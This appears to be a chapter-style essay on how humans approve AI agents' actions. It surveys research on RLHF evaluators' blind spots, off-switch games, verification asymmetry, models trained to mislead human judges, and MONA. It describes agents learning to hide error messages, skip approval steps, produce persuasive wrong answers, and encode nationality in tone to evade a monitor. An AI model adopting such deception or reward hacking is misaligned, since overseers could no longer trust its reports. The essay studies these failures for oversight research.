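An approver's blind spots do more damage when a developer trains the model on the approver's answers. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of an AI's behaviour and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

In one model, the evaluator sees only a log, assigns a probability to each thing that might have happened, and values the log at the probability-weighted average. J is the average true value of an AI's behaviour, and J_obs is the average value it appears to have. If the training method is based on the assumption that the evaluator saw everything, it selects the behaviour with the highest J_obs, even if another has a higher J.

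The evaluator can be wrong in either direction. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which they overestimate the AI's behaviour and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing an AI's behaviour with the truly best behaviour. In deceptive inflation, the AI looks better and the evaluator overestimates it more. In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the AI less, but the AI actually performs worse because it has given up something valuable to make a good impression. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done and leaves no time to plan the next step.

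They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training selects a behaviour that isn't truly best and the truly best one doesn't look best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. The selected behaviour has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best one, so its value of J_obs − J is larger. By the equation above, it must therefore have a higher E⁺ (deceptive inflation), a lower E⁻ (overjustification), or both.

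In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then install CUDA, a package that lets programs compute on the graphics card. Installing only the driver is worth 1 point, and installing both is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails and the log shows the error, the total is −4. The agent can also add a few characters to the command to suppress any error message, and a hidden failure is worth −5. A log that doesn't mention CUDA could therefore mean that the agent stopped after the driver or that it hid a failure.

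Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an evaluator who sees a log that doesn't mention CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. The evaluator values that log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. A hidden failure therefore gets a value of −2, while an honestly reported one gets −4. The table also gives a second case, in which CUDA installs only 10% of the time and the evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent hid a failure.

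| Agent's behaviour | First case: true value | First case: apparent value | Second case: true value | Second case: apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, honest logging is best, but training teaches the agent to hide errors because that looks better to the evaluator. This behavior is called deceptive inflation. Honest logging would look better only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a silent log concealed a failure.

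Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't always help, however. In the second case the agent should stop after installing the driver, because CUDA will probably fail. But the log then shows nothing about CUDA, and the suspicious evaluator rates such a log very low. Training therefore teaches the agent to try installing CUDA anyway, with full logging, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. This behavior, called overjustification, loses 3.5 points.

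These deliberately tiny examples use a simulated evaluator, so they don't measure how often real agents behave this way. The evaluator is idealized in that it calculates averages over everything that might have happened, which real people don't do. The researchers expect real feedback to cause problems at least as bad.

### When feedback reveals the true preference

A developer might try to correct for the evaluator's limited view. If the training method knew what the evaluator believed on seeing each log, it could credit the feedback to the events they had in mind. Lang and colleagues worked out when this recovers the evaluator's true values. Let **B** be the table of the evaluator's beliefs, which converts the values of complete histories into the values of logs, and let **Γ** convert rewards for individual situations into values of complete histories. Even with unlimited feedback, the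 true values can be recovered (up to a constant added to all of them, which changes no decision) exactly when

ker **B** ∩ im **Γ** = {0}

Any change to the rewards that alters how histories compare must also alter the evaluator's answer about at least one log. Otherwise, no amount of feedback can show whether the change is right.

The CUDA example does not meet this condition. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. If the evaluator considers the two versions equally likely, their answers depend only on the average of the two values. Both versions are actually worth 11, but values of 1 with error messages on and 21 with them off would produce the same answers, and an AI trained on those values would hide errors. In the researchers' simulation of the first case in the table, the agent still learned to hide errors even when the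 training method was given the evaluator's exact beliefs.

The training method can sometimes recover the value of an action even when its log is ambiguous. In another of their examples, the evaluator can't tell a quiet, successful installation from a skipped one. But the rewards involved in skipping also occur in other histories whose logs are unambiguous, so the method can calculate the value of skipping and then work out the value of the quiet installation.

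When the condition holds, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered values. Finding out what an evaluator believes is harder. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace beliefs about complete histories with beliefs about features, such as whether a robot hand grasped a ball. In an early experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes rewarded a simulated hand that was only in front of the ball, because it looked like it was grasping the ball. A system with an accurate model of their beliefs could reward actual grasping instead.

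For this version, it is enough that every feature combination that can really occur can be reproduced by scaling and adding the combinations evaluators believe they see. If no log ever makes evaluators think about hidden errors, their feedback can't reveal how much they mind such errors. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to estimate people's beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

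Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, train a second AI, the monitor, to read the complete record of the agent's work and point out deception. This avoids modelling beliefs. A verifier checks each accusation against the record, and the agent loses reward for each one the verifier confirms. In the first CUDA case, hiding errors looks one point better on average and failures occur half the time, so if the monitor caught every hidden failure, a penalty of more than two points each would make honest logging the better choice.

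Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier and large enough penalties, the agent's best strategy is not to deceive. The result still holds if the verifier makes some errors, provided that correct accusations score higher than wrong ones and the penalties remain large enough. In tests on small models, their method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0% more than the best alternative, and it still helped when the monitor was less capable than the agent. But the method depends on a complete record, so the developer can use it to learn what the agent did with an error message, but not that a colleague needed the database.

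### When the agent and the approver each know half

Sometimes the approver also knows something that the agent doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) modelled a robot that can act, switch itself off or wait for a human's permission. If the robot is unsure what the human wants and the human is reasonably rational, the robot does better by letting the human decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when the human doesn't know everything the AI knows.

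In one example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

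If the AI always asks but doesn't say which code it has, the user should approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average result of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the AI runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the version 2.0 code. A request then tells the user that the AI has the version 2.0 code, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So even an AI that shares the user's goals perfectly can have a reason to skip the approval step.

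That reason disappears if the prompt names the version the code was written for. The user can then refuse both mismatches, and the average is (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when the AI can tell a rational human everything it has observed, always letting the human decide does not lower the average payoff.

Passing on only part of it can have the opposite effect. In some of their games, the AI asks less often under the best joint strategy when the human is better informed or when there is a limited channel for messages, although the average result never gets worse. They also cite a related result from *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), that an AI trying to help can have an incentive to interfere with what the human observes.

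These games assume that the AI and the human want the same thing, that asking carries no penalty and that the human is rational. An agent following an attacker's instructions breaks the first assumption, so the results don't justify letting agents decide when to ask. A designer can still use the results to improve a prompt, by listing what the agent knows that the approver doesn't and including whatever could change the approver's answer. In the file-deletion example, adding the version number doubles the value of always asking.

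## Whether checking the action is easier than producing it

An approver who has all the relevant facts still has to work out whether the action is acceptable, and how long that takes depends on the task. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box, however long it took to solve. An agent can write an essay with 200 factual claims in a few minutes, but a person might need days to check them all.

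Both are cases of verification asymmetry, since a sudoku is easier to check than to solve and an essay is harder to check than to write. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) compares the effort of doing and checking several tasks. Engineers need years to build a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Proposing a diet of only bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years.

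Even if checking an action takes much less time than producing it, the check may still be too long for an approver in a hurry. If an agent does work that would take a skilled person ten hours, and checking takes 5% of that time, the check still takes half an hour. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision took between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on the screen. An approver who spends 30 seconds on a half-hour check has done a sixtieth of it.

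Wei lists five conditions that make it easy to train an AI on a task: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, a checker can handle many solutions at once, the result closely tracks the solution's real quality, and the checker can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. An approver deciding on one action needs agreement, speed and accuracy, but does not need bulk checking or ranking.

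Software can usually check tasks that meet all these conditions, so the requests that still need a person tend to be the ones that are hard to check. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, argues that these are also the tasks where people are most tempted to rely on AI. For example, deciding whether an exponential or a logistic law describes a growth process takes about as much competence as building the model, and a plausible error may be harder to catch than to avoid. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) similarly argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more concentration than writing it, because the reviewer first has to reconstruct the author's logic.

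*EduPanel* provides measurements for one such task. Its experts could see everything they needed in the teaching videos, yet they caught only 44% of the planted errors in the AI's scores and disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct outputs. The likelihood ratio of their approvals, for wrong versus correct outputs, was therefore 0.56 / 0.90 = 0.62, no better than that of people who saw only a short description in Hossain and colleagues' study.

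### What a machine-checked proof leaves for people to check

A mathematical proof written for a proof assistant is close to the best case for checking. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that tests every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) uses such proofs as an example of AI output that is hard to produce but comparatively easy to check. The AI may have searched for days and produced a proof too long for anyone to read, but if Lean accepts it, the theorem follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file, and nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning.

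Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they wanted proved. Suppose a mathematician asks an AI to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The AI writes a formal statement that for every number n, there are primes p and q, both larger than n, that differ by at most 2. The proof checker Lean will accept a short proof of this, because p and q can be the same prime. The AI has only proved that there are infinitely many primes, a result known since Euclid. Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the statement as written, so the mathematician has to notice that "at most 2" should be "exactly 2".

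An agent might prove that its sorting function always returns a list in ascending order, but the proof could be valid even if the function always returned an empty list. The statement being proved also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

Reading a short statement, its definitions and any extra assumptions is much less work than reading a long proof. For ordinary software, however, the statement may be long. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* and the discussion below it, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) considers a contractor who delivers a large piece of code. Wentworth argues that formally stating what the code should do would take at least as much work as writing it, even for a customer who knows exactly what they want.

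Asking an AI to write the statement too doesn't solve this. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that language models are better at judging a given solution than at listing everything that should count as acceptable. Their lists leave things out without any sign of it, so a person has to look for the omissions.

### The dispute between Wentworth and Christiano

Wentworth disagrees with Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, about how often checking work is easier than producing it. The answer affects how much people can safely delegate to AI.

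The idea that checking is easier comes partly from computer science, where NP is a class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Mathematicians widely believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check. Wentworth objected that this argument is nearly circular, since it only applies to problems chosen for being easy to check. His counterexample is the halting problem, which asks whether a program will eventually stop. It is easy to produce a program that stops, such as one that prints "hello" and ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can check for every possible program whether it stops.

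Christiano replied that a customer doesn't have to accept an arbitrary program. If someone delivers one that stops only if some deep mathematical question has a certain answer, the customer can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. Likewise, someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.000001 inches tall can ask for a taller pile instead of looking for a better ruler.

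Refusing every action the approver doesn't understand raises the false refusal rate, because some of those actions will be fine, but it can prevent a lot of harm.

Wentworth replied that sending work back helps only if the approver notices that it is hard to check. An adversary would look for proposals that seem simple but aren't. In the discussion of Wentworth's 2024 post, one commenter distinguishes between outputs that a reviewer is unsure about, and can ask to have explained, and outputs that the reviewer confidently misjudges. The commenter thinks a good reviewer will rarely be confidently wrong. That may be true of honest mistakes, but an adversary would try to cause such errors.

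In an invented example, 85 of 100 proposals are sound, 10 have a flaw the approver can see, and 5 have a flaw the approver can't see. The approver sends back the 10. If the agent replaces each rejected proposal with a new one that has the same chances of each kind of flaw, the approver eventually approves 5 flawed proposals for every 85 sound ones, so 5.6% of approved proposals are flawed. If the agent instead revises each rejected proposal only until the approver stops objecting, all 10 may come back with their flaws hidden, and 15% of approved proposals will be flawed even though the approver behaves the same way in both cases.

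Christiano also argued that a check doesn't have to catch everything. Investigators often catch fraud with far less effort than it took to commit, and a meaningful chance of catching bad work may be enough to make delegation worthwhile. Wentworth answered that reviewing papers seems easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss things; if a missed error meant death, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that hardly anyone would feel competent to write papers under that rule either. How reliable a check has to be depends on how much harm a missed error would do. Catching half the errors is useful when an agent drafts emails, but catching half the payments to fraudsters may not be enough to let it make payments.

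Both sides also use shopping as an example. Jan Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk by another alignment researcher, points out that choosing a smartphone is much easier than building one. Wentworth expects that research into the keyboard, fridge and other goods at home would show that most have unnecessary faults the buyer would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. A commenter replies that buyers with limited time still get good value from such purchases, and that research into popular products mostly reveals good features they hadn't noticed.

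Someone buying a phone can compare screens and prices, but not faults they don't know to look for. Similarly, someone approving a website built by an AI agent can judge how it looks and whether the buttons work, but they learn little from this about whether it leaks customers' data.

The halting problem means that no check is easy for every possible action, but few agents need permission to run programs whose behaviour depends on deep mathematics. Christiano's reply is convincing for an approval step when refusing an action does little harm and the agent isn't searching for whatever gets approved. Wentworth's objection is stronger when an attacker controls the agent or training has rewarded the agent for getting approvals.

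### Confirming one flaw and ruling out all of them

Christiano asked for an example of software with a weakness that people would struggle to recognise even after someone pointed it out. Wentworth replied that a lack of known examples is very weak evidence that such weaknesses are rare, because people would usually fail to notice them. Christiano answered that people could look for flaws that take an hour or ten hours to recognise. Software security is a good place to look, because someone who claims to have found a weakness can prove it by carrying out the attack. Christiano had looked at some entries to a contest for code that looks innocent but misbehaves, and thought that laypeople could recognise the trick quickly once someone pointed it out.

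Even if Christiano is right about this, approvers usually have a harder job. To refuse an action, they need to find only one serious flaw, but approving it implies that it has no serious flaw anywhere. Suppose one line of a 200-line script uploads the customer database to an outside server. If someone points to line 143, the approver has only one line to read. Without that hint, an approver who carefully reads 50 lines chosen at random has a 25% chance of reading the harmful one. An attacker who knows that people read the beginning most carefully can lower the chance further by putting the harmful line near the end.

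Testing has a similar limit. A program that fails on one input in ten will still pass 30 random tests about 4% of the time, and one that fails only on a particular customer's name will almost always pass. Even after fixing each flaw that turns up, the approver still has to decide whether any are left. An AI critic that points out flaws can make refusing much easier, but its failure to find any doesn't prove that there are none.

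### Evidence attached to an action

Sometimes the producer can supply information that makes a hard check easy. Suppose an agent claims that 8,051 is the product of two primes. Someone with only the number would have to try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until they reached 83, the 23rd prime. If the agent supplies the factors, 83 and 97, the checker can multiply them once to confirm the product. To confirm that both factors are prime, the checker only has to try dividing each by 2, 3, 5 and 7, which is enough for numbers this small.

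When someone multiplies two large primes to get a number hundreds of digits long, a computer can check the factors almost instantly, but finding them from the product alone is practically impossible. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) notes that the security of the internet depends on this difficulty. So the claim that such a number is the product of two primes is easy to check only if the factors come with it.

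The checker doesn't have to trust whoever supplied the factors, because wrong factors give the wrong product. If the agent had only written "I have verified that this number is the product of two primes", the checker would have to trust the agent or find the factors independently. The factors prove only that claim. They don't show that nobody else knows them, which matters if the number is protecting a secret.

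An approval prompt can work the same way. When an agent asks to delete a folder because a backup exists, the software can compare every file with the backup and list those without an identical copy. If the list is empty, the approver knows in seconds that the backup is complete, but not whether a colleague needs the folder this afternoon. The software should produce the list, not the agent, for the same reason that Hossain and colleagues want the software to supply the file and recipient.

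People can also make checking easier by preparing evidence in advance. Wei notes that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and that tests with good coverage save a reviewer from reading the code line by line. Hamel Husain (2026), in *"It's Hard to Eval" Is a Product Smell*, recommends first designing AI products so that their output is easy to verify, then building formal evaluations. One of Husain's examples is an agent that answers business questions, such as what a product's net revenue was. If the agent gives only a figure, the user may have to redo the analysis to check it. The agent could instead show the sales and refunds behind the figure, alongside a total that the finance department has already confirmed.

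The best form of evidence depends on the task and the person. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) suggests that a coding agent should show people the rendered web page so they can judge the design at a glance, instead of defaulting to tests or a code diff. It leaves open how to measure whether one way of checking is better than another. Researchers could test this by planting faulty actions, showing reviewers the same faulty work with different kinds of evidence, and comparing the catch rates.

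Giving a reviewer more material does not always make an action easier to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. When the interface listed the agent's steps with summaries in between, participants missed small errors that had a large effect on the answer. Such a list shows what the agent did, but the reviewer still has to find the step that went wrong.

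### Why actions are hard to check

Better evidence can't make every action easy to check, because the difficulty has different causes. *benchmarking real work* separates tasks with unclear goals from tasks with clear goals where it is hard to tell whether the goal was met. The second group includes several quite different problems, and a few minutes of review helps more with some than with others.

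| Why it is hard to check | Example | What a few minutes can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has defined what counts as good | Choosing the fridge that best fits a person's long-term values | Whether the person likes it now |
| The check is simple but long | Fact-checking an essay with 200 claims | Whether a small sample of the claims is true |
| The check needs expertise | Choosing between two models of a growth process | Very little, unless the approver is an expert |
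| A single flaw could be anywhere | Looking for security holes in a contractor's code | Whether a flaw that someone points out is real |
| The approver can't see the deciding fact | Deleting a database that a colleague is using | Nothing, until someone supplies the fact |
| The deciding evidence doesn't exist yet | A paper's claim about what causes inflammation after skull surgery | Whether the paper has obvious statistical faults |
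| The result depends on many other parts | One of 100 components in a product that launches only once | Whether the component meets its own specification |
| The consequences take months or years | A new diet | Whether there is an obvious objection |

The examples of the fridge, the contractor's code, the surgery paper and the 100 components come from Wentworth's side of the 2024 discussion. In the components example, the product fails if any one of 100 workers makes a mistake. Even after it fails, a worker may be unable to tell whether their own component caused the failure.

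When a check is too long for one person, several people can divide the claims between them. Checking a sample takes less work but is likely to catch only widespread errors. If 10 of an essay's 200 claims are false, a random sample of 20 will include at least one of them about two times in three, which makes sampling a reasonable way to catch a careless agent. If only one claim is false, the sample will include it one time in ten, however important that claim is.

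If the approver lacks the expertise to check an action, the request has to go to someone who has it, and more time will help the original approver little. If the evidence needed to judge the action doesn't exist yet, even an expert can't settle the question by reading. An organisation can still ask someone to approve such an action, but that person is then accepting the risk without having checked the outcome.

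Matters of taste are different because the approver may be the one who decides what is acceptable. If an agent proposes three colours for a person's living room, the person's approval settles the question as long as they can see the colours properly. Their long-term satisfaction with the fridge also depends on noise, repairs and running costs, which their immediate preference may not reflect.

### When training rewards approval of hard-to-check work

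An experiment appeared to show that training a model on human approval makes its errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after training.

In one task, the model read a question about a long story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, who could read the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one, during which they could write tests and run the code. The researchers got the correct answers from judges without a time limit and, for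 the programs, from an average of 34 tests per problem.

The researchers automated the rewards during training because having people supply them would have cost too much. For the questions, they used two reward models, which are AI models that predict human judgements. One had learned from judgements on this kind of question and the other from general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

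| | Approval rate, change | Wrong answers judged correct, before → after | All judgements that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After the models were trained, people approved more of their answers, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model, and cites the experiment as evidence that training can make a model more convincing without making it better. With the task-specific reward model, people misjudged answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random.

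The judges kept up their effort. Those assessing programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's wrong arguments were more consistent and came with more convincing invented evidence. Its programs were harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the students wrote. One program passed all of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

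Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of standard training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training was far from standard. The program had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward models didn't see the story at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can increase its reward only by sounding correct. In reruns of the original setup, the model learned to favor a single option, A or B, and chose it about 98% of the time.

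Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer language model, giving both the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the language model gained reward at the expense of correctness. When they kept the newer language model but cut the stories short again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human judgements or retrain on the programming task. On that task, the program had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

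In a reply published with the forum version of the critique, Wen's team defended the setup as realistic. They wrote that many companies cut long inputs to save computing power, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long text against every answer either. But the paper hadn't mentioned these choices, which undermine its claim that the effect arises from ordinary training. The critics agree that rewarding approval can give a model a reason to mislead people, but doubt only that this experiment shows how often it happens.

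The critique does not invalidate the measurements of the human judges, since real people did approve most of the trained model's wrong answers to the questions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that experienced people with a few minutes to check can fail to recognise a persuasive wrong answer, but weak evidence that normal training produces such answers. The repeat also gives developers who train on approvals a reason to check beforehand whether the people or models giving the rewards have the material they need to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

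## Approving before the consequences are known

A manager who lets an agent give an outside contractor access to the customer database may not find out for a year whether that was a mistake. The manager has to decide by predicting the consequences. If the consequences come too late, or somebody else deals with them, the manager never learns which predictions were wrong, and may be no better at predicting after a thousand approvals.

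### When experience improves an approver's judgement

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other experts whose intuition was remarkably good. The two psychologists expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's quick judgement is trustworthy if the situation contains valid cues (signs visible at the time that reliably go with what happens later) and the expert has practised with those cues for a long time and received rapid, clear feedback on past judgements. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions researchers can specify.

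Nurses in neonatal intensive care could recognise that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. They could learn to do this because the infants showed signs of infection, the nurses saw many infants, and the test soon showed whether they had been right. Stockbrokers have no reliable signs to learn from. If public information predicted how a share would do, the price would already reflect it, so even decades of practice can't teach anyone to make that prediction.

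In a 1992 review that Kahneman and Klein draw on, James Shanteau compared how well experienced people performed in different occupations. Livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors did well, while clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did poorly. Experts did better at tasks with predictable outcomes, plenty of practice, good feedback and material that stayed the same while they examined it. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at only some of their tasks. An auditor may be reliable when assessing unpaid invoices but much less reliable when assessing signs of fraud.

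A developer who is very good at judging code changes may have no skill in judging access permissions, even though requests for both arrive in the same kind of prompt. The developer may feel equally confident about both, but Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Robin Hogarth calls learning environments where this happens "wicked", and those where feedback is accurate "kind". His example is an early twentieth-century physician who often correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid. The physician checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands in between, so he gave them the disease. An approver can be misled in a similar way if an agent asks to switch off a security alarm that keeps going off. Once the approver agrees, the alarms stop, which looks like proof that nothing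 was wrong.

| Conditions for learning | Occupation | Agent action |
|---|---|---|
| Valid cues, quick and clear feedback | Chess master choosing a move | Changing the layout of a web page |
| Late, sparse or ambiguous feedback | Psychotherapist making a long-term prediction about a patient | Giving a contractor access to customer data |
| Very weak cues | Stockbroker choosing shares | Buying shares |
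| Misleading feedback | The physician who spread typhoid | Switching off an alarm |

An agent action's place in this table depends partly on the organisation. For example, approvers would learn much more about access permissions if a security team told them about every misuse within a day.

Most approval steps give approvers incomplete feedback. A refused action never runs, so nobody finds out whether it would have done harm. When an approved action does harm, the person who repairs the damage may not trace it back to the approval. If an approver allows 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and hears about only 2, harmful actions will seem one-fifth as common as they are. Planting test actions with known right answers can help, because the software can immediately show approvers whether they chose correctly, but this teaches them only about the kinds of action that testers thought to plant.

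Even complete feedback needs interpreting, since an approver may allow a well-tested update and then see the launch fail because of a power cut. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI training, where common methods reward an agent based on what happened, whether or not the agent could have anticipated it. For important actions, an approver can write down what they expect to happen and what might go wrong, then compare the note with the result.

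Klein's "premortem" is a quick way to find out what might go wrong with a plan. The people behind the plan imagine that it has ended in disaster and take two minutes to write down why. The premise is that people think of more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain. Two minutes is too long to spend on every command, but it is reasonable for a plan to move a company's data to a new server.

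When the cues are weak, a formula may predict better than a person. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, in which formulas predicted better than professionals in 63 studies and worse in only 8. Much of the advantage came from consistency, since a formula always gives the same result for the same facts. Kahneman and Klein recommend formulas for approving personal loans, where defaults are rare and hard to predict, but want people to keep monitoring how well the formulas work.

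### Checking before an action or after it

An organisation can also let the agent act and have a person review the action afterwards. The reviewer can then see some of the consequences instead of having to predict them all, but some of the harm may be permanent.

Suppose a check costs the same before or after, and an unacceptable action does a certain amount of harm. Checking before the action prevents, on average, a share of that harm equal to the catch rate. Checking afterwards undoes a share equal to the catch rate multiplied by reversibility. So checking before saves more when

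catch rate before > catch rate after × reversibility

The table compares two invented cases. The 14% catch rate before the action is roughly what Anthropic's testers achieved, and the other inputs are assumptions.

| | Deletion with a backup | Secret posted in public |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate before | 14% | 14% |
| Catch rate after | 95% | 95% |
| Reversibility | 90% | 5% |
| Harm avoided by checking before | 14% | 14% |
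| Harm avoided by checking after | 85.5% | 4.8% |
| Harm avoided by doing both | 87.5% | 18.1% |

For the deletion, checking afterwards avoids about six times as much harm, and adding an approval step before the action improves the total by only two percentage points. For the secret, checking before is nearly three times as effective as checking after, but it still lets through 86% of the harm. That is a reason to look for something better than this approver, such as software that refuses to post any file containing customer records. (The last row assumes that the later reviewer is equally good at catching the actions that the approver missed.)

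With these catch rates, checking afterwards is better whenever people can undo more than about 15% of the harm (0.14 / 0.95). That threshold rises to 84% for an approver who catches 80% of unacceptable actions beforehand. With such an approver, checking before and checking afterwards are almost equally good for the deletion.

Reversibility also depends on how quickly someone notices the problem. If the company keeps backups for 30 days and people notice 30% of the bad deletions only after that, average reversibility falls from 90% to 63%, and checking afterwards avoids 60% of the harm. A leaked password may do little damage if its owner changes it within a minute, but nobody can make people forget a leaked medical record they have read.

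An average reversibility of 90% may mean that the company recovers nine-tenths of the files every time, or that it recovers all of them nine times out of ten and none the tenth time. A company that couldn't survive losing them all shouldn't decide by the average. Approval beforehand also makes the agent wait, but if someone finds a mistake only afterwards, other work may already depend on it.

Checking afterwards also gives the original approvers the feedback they need to improve, provided they see the results. Reviewing a sample of completed actions can therefore be worthwhile even where approval beforehand is still necessary.

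### Training an agent to follow a person's foresight

A developer training an agent must similarly choose whether to reward an action for the consequences a person expects or for its actual consequences.

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano proposed relying on a person's expectations. An agent called Arthur estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur predicts the ratings, so Hugh doesn't have to give one every time. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano later expressed the idea as choosing the action *a* that maximizes V(*a*), which is how good the operator would consider *a* on reflection. A full definition would also have to specify what counts as reflection.

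A goal-directed agent would instead choose whatever action achieves its goal, including in ways Hugh never imagined. Christiano recognises that this can be an advantage. In chess, for example, the best move may depend on consequences Hugh can't anticipate.

*MONA*, by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, turned a similar idea into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that come after it. If rᵢ is the reward at step i and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight, the agent learns to choose actions that maximize

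rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

With MONA, it learns to maximize

rᵢ + Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later on. The developer lets the agent complete whole tasks, cuts the record into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and trains on each step as if it were a separate task. The optimization is short-sighted, but the agent can still learn long plans if the overseer recognises that each step is useful. The overseer must not base the approval on what happened afterwards.

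Approving an agent's actions before their consequences are known removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together. An early step that only sets up a later one earns nothing extra unless the overseer approves of it.

In one experiment, a language model handled invented loan applications. It first wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application after reading only the summary. The researchers set up the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Checking whether income exceeded expenses gave the correct decision 70% of the time. Each correct decision scored +1 and each wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3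 = 0.4.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent scored more than 0.4, although an AI monitor found almost no mentions of nationality in its summaries. The agent had learned to describe English applicants in a gloomier tone. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. When she was listed as Welsh, the agent mentioned her "very low debt-to-income ratio", but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it warned about her "extremely low margin". Changing applicants' nationalities in this way greatly reduced the agent's score, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality.

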